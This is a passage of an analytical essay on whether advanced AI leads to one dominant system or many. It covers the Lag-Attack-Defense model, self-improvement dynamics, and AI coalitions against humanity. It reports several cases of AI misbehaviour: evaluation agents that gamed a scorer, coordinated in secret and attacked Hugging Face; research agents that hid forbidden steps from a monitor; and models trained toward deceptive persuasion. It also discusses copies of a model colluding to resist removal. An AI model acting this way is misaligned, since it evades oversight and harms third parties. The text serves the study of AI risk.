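Secure borders would limit the losses further. If settlers can defend a star system with few resources, careless rivals can take only what nobody has claimed yet.

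### An estimate of the loss

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk used the strength of such defences to estimate how much of the future's value would be lost if nobody restrained power-maximisers. The commenter thought defenders were about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, meaning that whoever reached resources first could protect them with little effort. This gave an expected loss of about 20 per cent of the future's value.

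The argument for a defensive advantage is that places in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so an attacker would need much more than a defender. The commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. Carlsmith, who says he isn't an expert on the physics of settling space, is surprised by how confident some people are about a defensive advantage.

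The figure of 20 per cent assumes that power-maximisers would take almost everything if attackers had the advantage and almost nothing if defenders did. If they took only half when attackers had the advantage, the expected loss would be 10 per cent. If they took everything in that case, and also claimed a tenth of all resources before anyone else when defenders had the advantage, it would be 28 per cent. The estimate also leaves out the other handicaps, such as scruples and uneven persuasion. On these assumptions, an expected loss of 20 per cent means a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything, not that the future would probably be a fifth worse.

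The commenter treated vacuum decay as a separate danger. In this hypothetical process, empty space collapses into a more stable state, and the collapse spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches. The commenter gave a roughly 40 per cent chance that agents in our universe could cause it. If they could, someone with very few resources could destroy everything unless others could prevent it everywhere, and guarding individual star systems would be useless.

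## What decides whether one system or many hold power

If the first very capable AI disabled its rivals before they could protect themselves, competition would end and the future would depend on that AI's objective. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out when this would happen.

### Lag, attack and defence

The simplest version has two AIs. The first wants to pursue its goals without interference, so it prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the second. The second expects this and prepares a defence. Four durations describe the race:

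- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time runs from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and put up a defence.

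The first AI becomes the only power if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Takeoff time is missing from this condition because it cancels out when it is the same for both AIs, whether that is a week or ten years. The first AI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time, while the second is safe after the lag plus its own takeoff time and defence time.

If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even when its rival starts on the same day. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before its rival has finished taking off. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that both situations are fairly likely. For the first, they cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when neither side invests much. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker needs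 only one that the defender missed. A defender with far more resources might find nearly all the flaws, which could give the defender the advantage. Two superintelligences would have enormous resources, so evidence from small budgets may not apply to them.

Nobody knows how long the lag, defence and attack would last, so the model is more useful with probabilities. In an invented example, the three durations are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The lag averages 49 days with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 days, defence time averages 30 days with a standard deviation of 15, and attack time averages 90 days with a standard deviation of 30. Lag plus defence minus attack then averages −11 days, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 15² + 30²), or about 39 days. The leader wins if this total is above zero, so its probability of winning is about 39 per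 cent.

| Change to the example | Chance of a single victor |
|---|---|
| No change | 39% |
| The lag averages 98 days | 83% |
| The lag averages 14 days | 12% |
| Attack and defence both take half as long | 77% |
| Attack and defence both take twice as long | 16% |
| The leader's takeoff takes 40 days longer than its rival's | 10% |

When attack and defence both speed up, the leader benefits, because its rival's lag stays the same and makes up more of the total time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which slowing both down helps the rival. If attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the rival is 51 days behind, the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer, the leader would need 150 days, but its rival would be safe after 126.

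The two takeoff times differ in the last row, so they no longer cancel out. If the leader spent 40 extra days making its AI safe and its rival skipped this work, the leader would lose most of its chance of becoming the only power.

### Whether the leader would attack

The simple model assumes exactly two AIs, both of which know who is ahead. The leader always attacks and its rival always defends, each as soon as it can and without knowing what the other has chosen. They interact only once and can't make a deal, and an attack succeeds if and only if the target hasn't finished its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax several of these assumptions.

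A leader with a choice would weigh attacking its rival against leaving it alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 40 and a failed attack 20. The leader then gains on average from attacking if its chance of winning is above 25 per cent. If a failed attack is worth nothing, because others retaliate or refuse to trade, the chance must be above 40 per cent. With its 39 per cent chance in the example above, the leader would attack in the first case but not in the second.

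Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, since a rival left alone may interfere and could eventually overtake them. They expect the rival to defend itself even with little hope of success, because a failed defence would be no worse than none.

Letting both AIs choose whether to attack or defend changes little. If the second AI attacked instead of defending, it would win only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time, which has a probability of about 0.3 per cent in the example. The leader might also strike while the second AI was still preparing.

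Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AI that may be behind has less chance of winning and more reason to fear an attack, so defence becomes more attractive. Having many rivals also favours defence. To become the only power, the leader must defeat them all, and each attack takes longer if the leader has to divide its resources. If it had a 39 per cent chance against each of three rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 6 per cent chance of defeating all three. The outcomes would probably not be independent, because all three rivals might share a flaw. Rivals built in different ways would be harder to defeat together.

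The assumption that the AIs can't bargain is more doubtful. War wastes resources, so both sides could usually gain from a deal that avoided it. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational opponents may fight anyway if they have reasons to mislead each other about their strength, or if they can't trust each other to keep a promise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both would be true of AIs. A weaker AI that gave up resources for peace would become weaker still, and the stronger one could attack it later. This argument would be much less convincing if advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an agreement, as Bostrom suggested in 2004.

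### How growth magnifies a lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an example where the course of takeoff does matter. One project leads its rival by six months. Its AI takes nine months to get from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader then has a superintelligence three months before the rival's AI starts driving most of its own improvement.

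In the simple Lag-Attack-Defense model, an attack's success doesn't depend on how much more capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if it did, the course of takeoff could matter. A much more capable attacker would probably also need less time, so fast growth could shorten the attack time even if the lag stayed the same.

If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival.

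| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 4 times | 64 times |
| Week | about 400 times | about 70 million times |

Recent growth is near the second row. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 a year, doubling it about every three months. At that rate, a two-month lead means having about 1.5 times as much effective computing power. The estimates rely mainly on data up to 2024, and some newer estimates of progress in algorithms are considerably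 higher.

A factor of 400 is easier to interpret as 400 times as many AI workers than as 400 times as much intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The size of a lead therefore depends on the measure used, and even a very large ratio may not be enough to win a war.

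*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI systems do all the research on AI. On this view, progress would compound exponentially, and the gap between the leader and everyone else could only grow. But if two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the second stays the same number of months behind, and the ratio between them stays constant. For the ratio to keep growing, the leader has to grow faster than its rivals, or the growth rate has to keep rising.

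Rivals can also learn from the leader. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the spread of technology closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the leader and a rival every month. If that fraction were 10 per cent and the two projects otherwise made equal progress, the gap would halve in under seven months. A leader could slow this by keeping its discoveries secret, but its rivals might still make the same discoveries themselves.

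### How long each improvement takes

Capability could double every week only if AI systems did most of the research themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, so each gain speeds the next. Ord argues that the process depends heavily on its generation time, the time needed to complete one round of improvement.

Some rounds of AI improvement take much longer than others. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Designing better pretraining, the first large stage of a model's training, takes months. An AI can rewrite some of the software around a finished model in seconds. But the fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly.

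A thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates what could happen if generation time kept shrinking. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years, their speed would be infinite. In a smooth version of this process, a leader 60 days ahead of its rival is faster by a factor of 1 + 60/r, where r is the number of days until the leader's speed would become infinite. The factor is 3 with 30 days left and 61 with one day left.

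Ord thinks real systems are very unlikely to behave like this for long, because each round will take some minimum time. He suggests growth might speed up while generation time falls, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit. If two rivals followed this path a few months apart, the ratio between them would widen, stay steady for a while, and then shrink as the second approached the same limit. The leader would have to use its advantage before it shrank. However, different projects might reach different limits, so the second might never catch up, or might end up ahead.

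The lead also has to be long compared with a generation, the time it takes to train a successor. If a generation takes four months, a two-month lead is half a generation. If it takes one day, the same lead is about 60 generations. If each generation is 1 per cent more capable than the last, 60 generations would make the leader about 1.8 times as capable as its rival. At 10 per cent, the leader would be about 300 times as capable.

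### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

These gains may shrink, because discoveries tend to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between AI doing the research and AI making progress accelerate by itself, without more human researchers or computing power. Progress could slow down even with AI doing all the work. They find that the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

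- how much progress in algorithms a given growth in research effort produces
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI
- how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

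Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, equivalent to 9 per cent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

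Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think each additional point is becoming more valuable. The average since 2025 may therefore understate the current effect. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation also omits the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more chips.

A shortage of chips could keep the feedback weak. If many new algorithms work well only at a larger scale, a leader with brilliant AI researchers might still have to wait for chips, and a rival with more chips could catch up. Acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader might then become very good at finding software flaws long before it was much better than its rivals at politics or manufacturing.

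*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) interprets preliminary evidence as suggesting that software advances alone could compress years of progress into months or less. This is compatible with a figure of 9 per cent, because feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough later. A small lead could therefore matter much more in the future than it does now. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerates in this way, even companies with similar technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

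### Why product launches are a poor measure of the lead

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the lag is the time between the starts of two takeoffs. The easiest way to estimate it is to measure how long one company's product takes to match another's, but the timing of product launches can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

A company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it, or keep it private permanently. If a rival releases a similar model as soon as training ends, the two launches could happen on the same day even though the first company had been months ahead. A follower may also match the leader's test results by training on the leader's published answers, without being able to make the next advance on its own. Companies whose models score the same can have very different amounts of computing power, which affects how fast each can improve. Comparisons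 of released models also leave out secret projects.

The acceleration might also be hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates a number similar to the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow. If it is above 1, improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. A company could pass this point before its progress visibly sped up, or make rapid progress without passing it. Outsiders would learn more from how long a company's development cycles take and how much each new system speeds up the next. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their cycles take.

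### From a lead to control

A large lead gives its holder control only if the holder can use it before rivals catch up. Cyberattacks might be the fastest way to do this. An AI that broke into a rival company's computers could delete the company's models or introduce small errors that spoiled its next training run. The AI would also have to find every backup copy and any projects it didn't know about.

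A longer lead over rivals allows time for slower ways of gaining power. A company could use its AI to earn money, buy computer chips and hire its rivals' staff, but this would probably take longer than a few months. Political influence also takes time to build, and elections are often years apart. Biological attacks would require physical preparation, which the attacker would have to hide from people with AI systems almost as capable as its own.

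A student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, uses nuclear weapons to show how long it can take to turn a discovery into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. The United States then led the Soviet Union by four years and didn't use that lead to take control of the world. Wu also argues that rivals need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate.

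The nuclear case is encouraging, but it shows only what a democratic government chose to do when it had just fought a world war. An AI might not share that government's reluctance to kill or its doubts about ruling other countries, and it might need much less than seven years to turn a discovery into a weapon.

### Coalitions against the leader

A leader that can't win with a single attack might still outgrow its rivals. It can use its wealth to buy more computers, which produce more wealth. Human empires and companies tend to become harder to manage when they grow very large, because their members have their own interests and share information slowly. An organisation made of AI systems with the same goals might avoid most of these problems and keep the advantages of size for much longer.

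Rivals that see this coming have a reason to join forces. If the leader has 40 per cent of the world's power and three others have 25, 20 and 15 per cent, the leader is stronger than any one of them but weaker than all three together. But they would have little time to act. If the leader's power doubled every six months and theirs every twelve, the leader would match the three combined after about seven months.

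A coalition against the leader is hard to form and hold together. Each member would prefer that the others do the fighting, and the leader can offer one of them a separate deal. The members also have to agree on when the leader has become too dangerous. If they succeed, the result could be a lasting balance among a few great powers. European states often allied against whichever of them seemed about to dominate the continent, and none of them conquered all the others. But they had years to notice a threat and negotiate, while fast AI growth might leave only weeks.

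Several powers could therefore survive even if one had a large lead, as long as growth was slow enough for the others to organise, or defence was easy enough for them to hold out until they did. The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out alliances, so it may overestimate the chance of a single victor when several AIs are closely matched.

### Alliances against people

Today people control the power stations, the chip factories and the law, which makes humanity the dominant power. AIs that want more freedom than people allow them could therefore have a reason to form a coalition against humanity, even if their objectives are quite different. One might want to make paperclips and another to prove theorems, but neither could do much if people switched it off or retrained it.

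Suppose that each of five AIs has a 10 per cent chance of seizing power alone, while together they have an 80 per cent chance and would share the world equally. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, joining the others is worth 16 per cent of the world to it on average, compared with 10 per cent for acting alone. If a fifth of the world would give it nearly everything it wants, joining raises its chance of getting that from 10 to 80 per cent. AIs with modest ambitions could therefore gain the most from joining.

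The conspirators would also have to trust one another. Any of them could warn people about the plot in return for a reward, and once they had won, the strongest could attack the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the same problems to prevent a leader and its rival from making peace. If they are right that AIs can't keep bargains, alliances against people should be difficult too. If AIs can make binding promises, war between them becomes less likely but a joint takeover becomes easier, so it would be inconsistent to expect AIs to cooperate well enough to avoid war but not well enough to conspire.

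People could try to make such plots harder by offering AIs better terms, rewarding those that report a conspiracy, and limiting private communication between AIs. These measures would work best early, while people still had something to offer and could understand what the AIs were saying.

If five AIs took over and divided the world among themselves, it would still be multipolar, so the number of powers alone doesn't show whether people are among them.

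### When many copies are one agent

Counting the powers is also difficult because companies can run thousands of copies of the same model. Wu counts AI systems as competitors only if they have different goals and none can destroy or control the others. By this standard, a million copies with the same goal of making as many paperclips as possible would count as one power, even if different companies owned the computers they ran on.

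Identical copies of an AI system can still have conflicting goals if each goal refers to the copy itself or to its owner. If each copy's goal is to stay in operation, two copies will compete for the last available computer. Copies that serve opposing clients in a lawsuit will work against each other. Copies can also become different over time as they receive different instructions and store different memories.

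Whether copies of a model count as one system or many depends mainly on how they behave when their owners' interests conflict with a preference the copies share. Two copies negotiating a contract are acting as separate agents if each tries to get the best terms for its client, but as one agent if both quietly steer towards terms that suit the model they came from. They might not need to communicate to coordinate, because each could predict the other's choice by considering what it would do in the other's place.

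Whether copies of a model act as one system or many may also depend on the situation. The copies could compete honestly in everyday business but cooperate if people decided to replace them all. Tests of everyday behaviour would then show independent agents, and people might not discover that the copies could act as one system until they tried to remove them.

Copies of a model can share a flaw even if they don't act as one agent. An attacker needs to find that flaw only once to use it against all of them, so a thousand companies that depend on the same model may be little safer than one. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, these companies would add very few obstacles for a leader that wanted to defeat them all.

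The number of agents could also fall without any attack. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let one unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every later AI. If several rival companies used that AI to design their next models, each might believe it owned an independent system. The companies would still compete for customers, but their models could all pursue the same hidden objective.

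## What present AI systems and companies show

Copies of AI models have already cooperated against the wishes of the people running them. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into vulnerable software by running tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

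### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test's creators estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs impossible to break into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any that had cheated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI hadn't set up the check they expected, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

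This resembles the theory of proxy objectives, because the score was a proxy for skill and left out the security of other companies. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers.

One researcher told METR's investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. Some agents may therefore have treated messages from other agents as instructions, which would make the attack partly a case of obeying the wrong party. The investigators did not study how training produced the behaviour.

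The copies behaved like a single agent in some ways. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of the 533 agents using the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. The copies also had conflicts, and their coordination sometimes broke down. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, so the incident doesn't show that copies would cooperate over something that only one of them could have.

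It also doesn't show how often AI systems behave like this in ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and most of the agents that found the message board had impossible tasks.

The investigation had limits too. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR hadn't seen them beforehand and didn't check them.

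OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage. The company paused some of its tests, closed the security hole it had found and erased the messages that agents had left for one another. It approved a restart on 7 July, but the fix hadn't changed what the agents were trying to do, and they were communicating again the next day.

### Training the behaviour away

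Developers can also try to change the behaviour itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

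The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Agreeing with a user's false beliefs | 26% |

Each score was the geometric mean of the results of three to five tests. If a method closed 80 per cent of the gap on three tests and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average would be 60 per cent, but the geometric mean would be zero. As with the sum of logarithms in the example with four goods, a high score on one test can't make up for failure on another. The geometric mean doesn't protect anything that the tests leave out, so Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents never saw. On that test, the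 best-scoring method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities.

They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because they made 44 to 221 attempts at each failure, whereas the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

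An earlier automated agent also had some success. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that the agent reduced political bias, agreement with users' false beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

These results are good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they know about it and can measure it. They are weaker evidence about the most capable systems, because the main experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. In an early trial on a much more capable model, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released version, but only on the same ten failures.

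The agents doing the research sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4 per cent of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. A monitor caught these cases, but nobody knows how many others it missed. If AI systems take over more of this work, reliable monitoring will matter as much as good methods.

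### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Misoptimisation requires an AI that pursues the wrong objective consistently. An AI that makes a different mistake each time could still cause serious accidents, but it would be less likely to carry out a long plan to gain power. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of error language models make. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

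error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, even though they were about equally accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern.

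The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model behaves less randomly, because it measures variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large model has 0.04 and 0.06. Incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent, even though the large model has less of both kinds of error.

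In another experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. If advanced AI develops in the same way, it may understand its makers' goal well before it can pursue any goal reliably.

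However, these tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched them well. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that the second kind would come to dominate if the objective were badly specified, because greater capability would reduce the other errors. Their results are therefore more reassuring about machines that drift towards strange goals of their own than about machines that faithfully optimise a bad proxy for what people want.

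Incoherence may also be easier to overcome than it looks. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, to about 1/32 with 32 answers. An AI system usually can't average its actions in the world, because many are irreversible, but a group of agents can check its members' work. In the OpenAI incident, one agent confirmed another's method for working out the answers before the group relied on it. The group kept trying to fool the scorer for days, even though many individual agents failed or stopped. Groups may therefore pursue a bad goal more steadily than tests of single models suggest. In a study published by Anthropic, teams of AI agents also produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

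### Winning customers, votes and attention

Those agents were cooperating, whereas value erosion depends on competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from what succeeds with an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote product descriptions, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

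One training method taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each person would think of the two versions. Both methods usually made the models more successful. After text feedback, Llama's product descriptions beat those of the untrained model 55.9 per cent of the time, a gain of 5.9 points over an even split. Qwen gained 7.5 points on social media but only 0.5 points in sales.

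Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before training and after text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
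| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter.

Some of the increases are less impressive than the percentages in the paper's abstract suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 per cent gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more flagged descriptions in a thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs the rate was the same before and after training. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much better supported, because it was large in every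 run.

Several increases also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, populist rhetoric rose by 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent, but disinformation in elections didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

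Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. Even if every additional misleading description had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only about 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in the simulation. A seller who removed every flagged description could have kept more than half the gain. Honesty was a small disadvantage in this market, though it might be a larger one where false claims are more persuasive or harder to check.

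Some of the flagged errors could be ordinary mistakes. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. In another example, the model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The experiment can't show whether a model had learned to deceive or only to add vivid details, though either would mislead a buyer.

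*Moloch's Bargain* is also evidence about proxy objectives, because the training rewarded an audience's approval rather than truth. A company without competitors might train its AI the same way to sell more. Competition adds a reason not to stop, but El and Zou didn't test this because they had no comparison group of sellers without rivals.

A company that controls access to a model can limit such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. No company controls access in this way to openly available models like the two in the main experiment.

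### A safety pledge under competition

AI developers also compete with one another. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

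Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

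Danger would be hard to measure even without competitors, but competition makes it harder. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. Longer studies might settle the matter, and a company with no rivals could wait for the results, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

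The change resembles the second mechanism in Bostrom's 2004 paper, in which those who protect something valuable scale back because they expect to lose. This could happen even if Anthropic still cared about safety. But a member of its staff, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many outside observers nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Zvi considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation, but not a wrong one.

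Some safeguards remained despite competition. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and says their cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its original version. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The company kept safeguards it could maintain while competing and gave up a promise that might have forced it to stop work while others continued. This is consistent with competition mainly removing the most burdensome protections, but one company's decision can't establish a general rule.

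### Dominant power and many generations

None of these systems held dominant power. The attack on Hugging Face weakened greatly early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time for reasons METR doesn't know. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, before any of the agents had found a way to fool the scorer. A machine that could prevent people from shutting it down might behave quite differently. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

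The evidence on competition covers even less of the process it is supposed to illustrate. El and Zou trained each model for a single round, whereas values would erode over many generations. In their most striking result, one round raised the share of posts containing disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. If every further round added the same 3.1 points, the share would reach about 33 per cent after ten rounds. If every round instead multiplied the share by 2.9, growth would have to slow before the fourth round, when the share would otherwise pass 100 per cent. The share could also fall, because real readers, unlike the simulated audience, can look things up and stop trusting a source that has misled them.

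## How the two dangers compare under different conditions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two dangers with a thought experiment in which each new AI that seeks power has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. In one future, a single superintelligence defeats all the others, so the chance that it is aligned is 10 per cent. In another, a large population of superintelligences survives, and about 10 per cent of them are aligned.

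They think humanity would probably do better in the second future. A tenth of the superintelligences would defend people's interests, and that might be enough to keep people alive. Even if most of the AIs were unaligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one, but they make an exception for persistent conflict. If the AIs fought long wars that nobody could win, people could die as bystanders even though many AIs were on their side. If such wars were likely enough, a single gamble on one AI might be safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate how likely these wars are.

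The comparison with small states is the weakest part of the argument. Small states have votes, ports or troops to offer their allies, but people might have nothing that a superintelligence needs. People's safety would then depend almost entirely on the aligned AIs, and on how much power those AIs still held after competing with other AIs.

### A model of one AI and many

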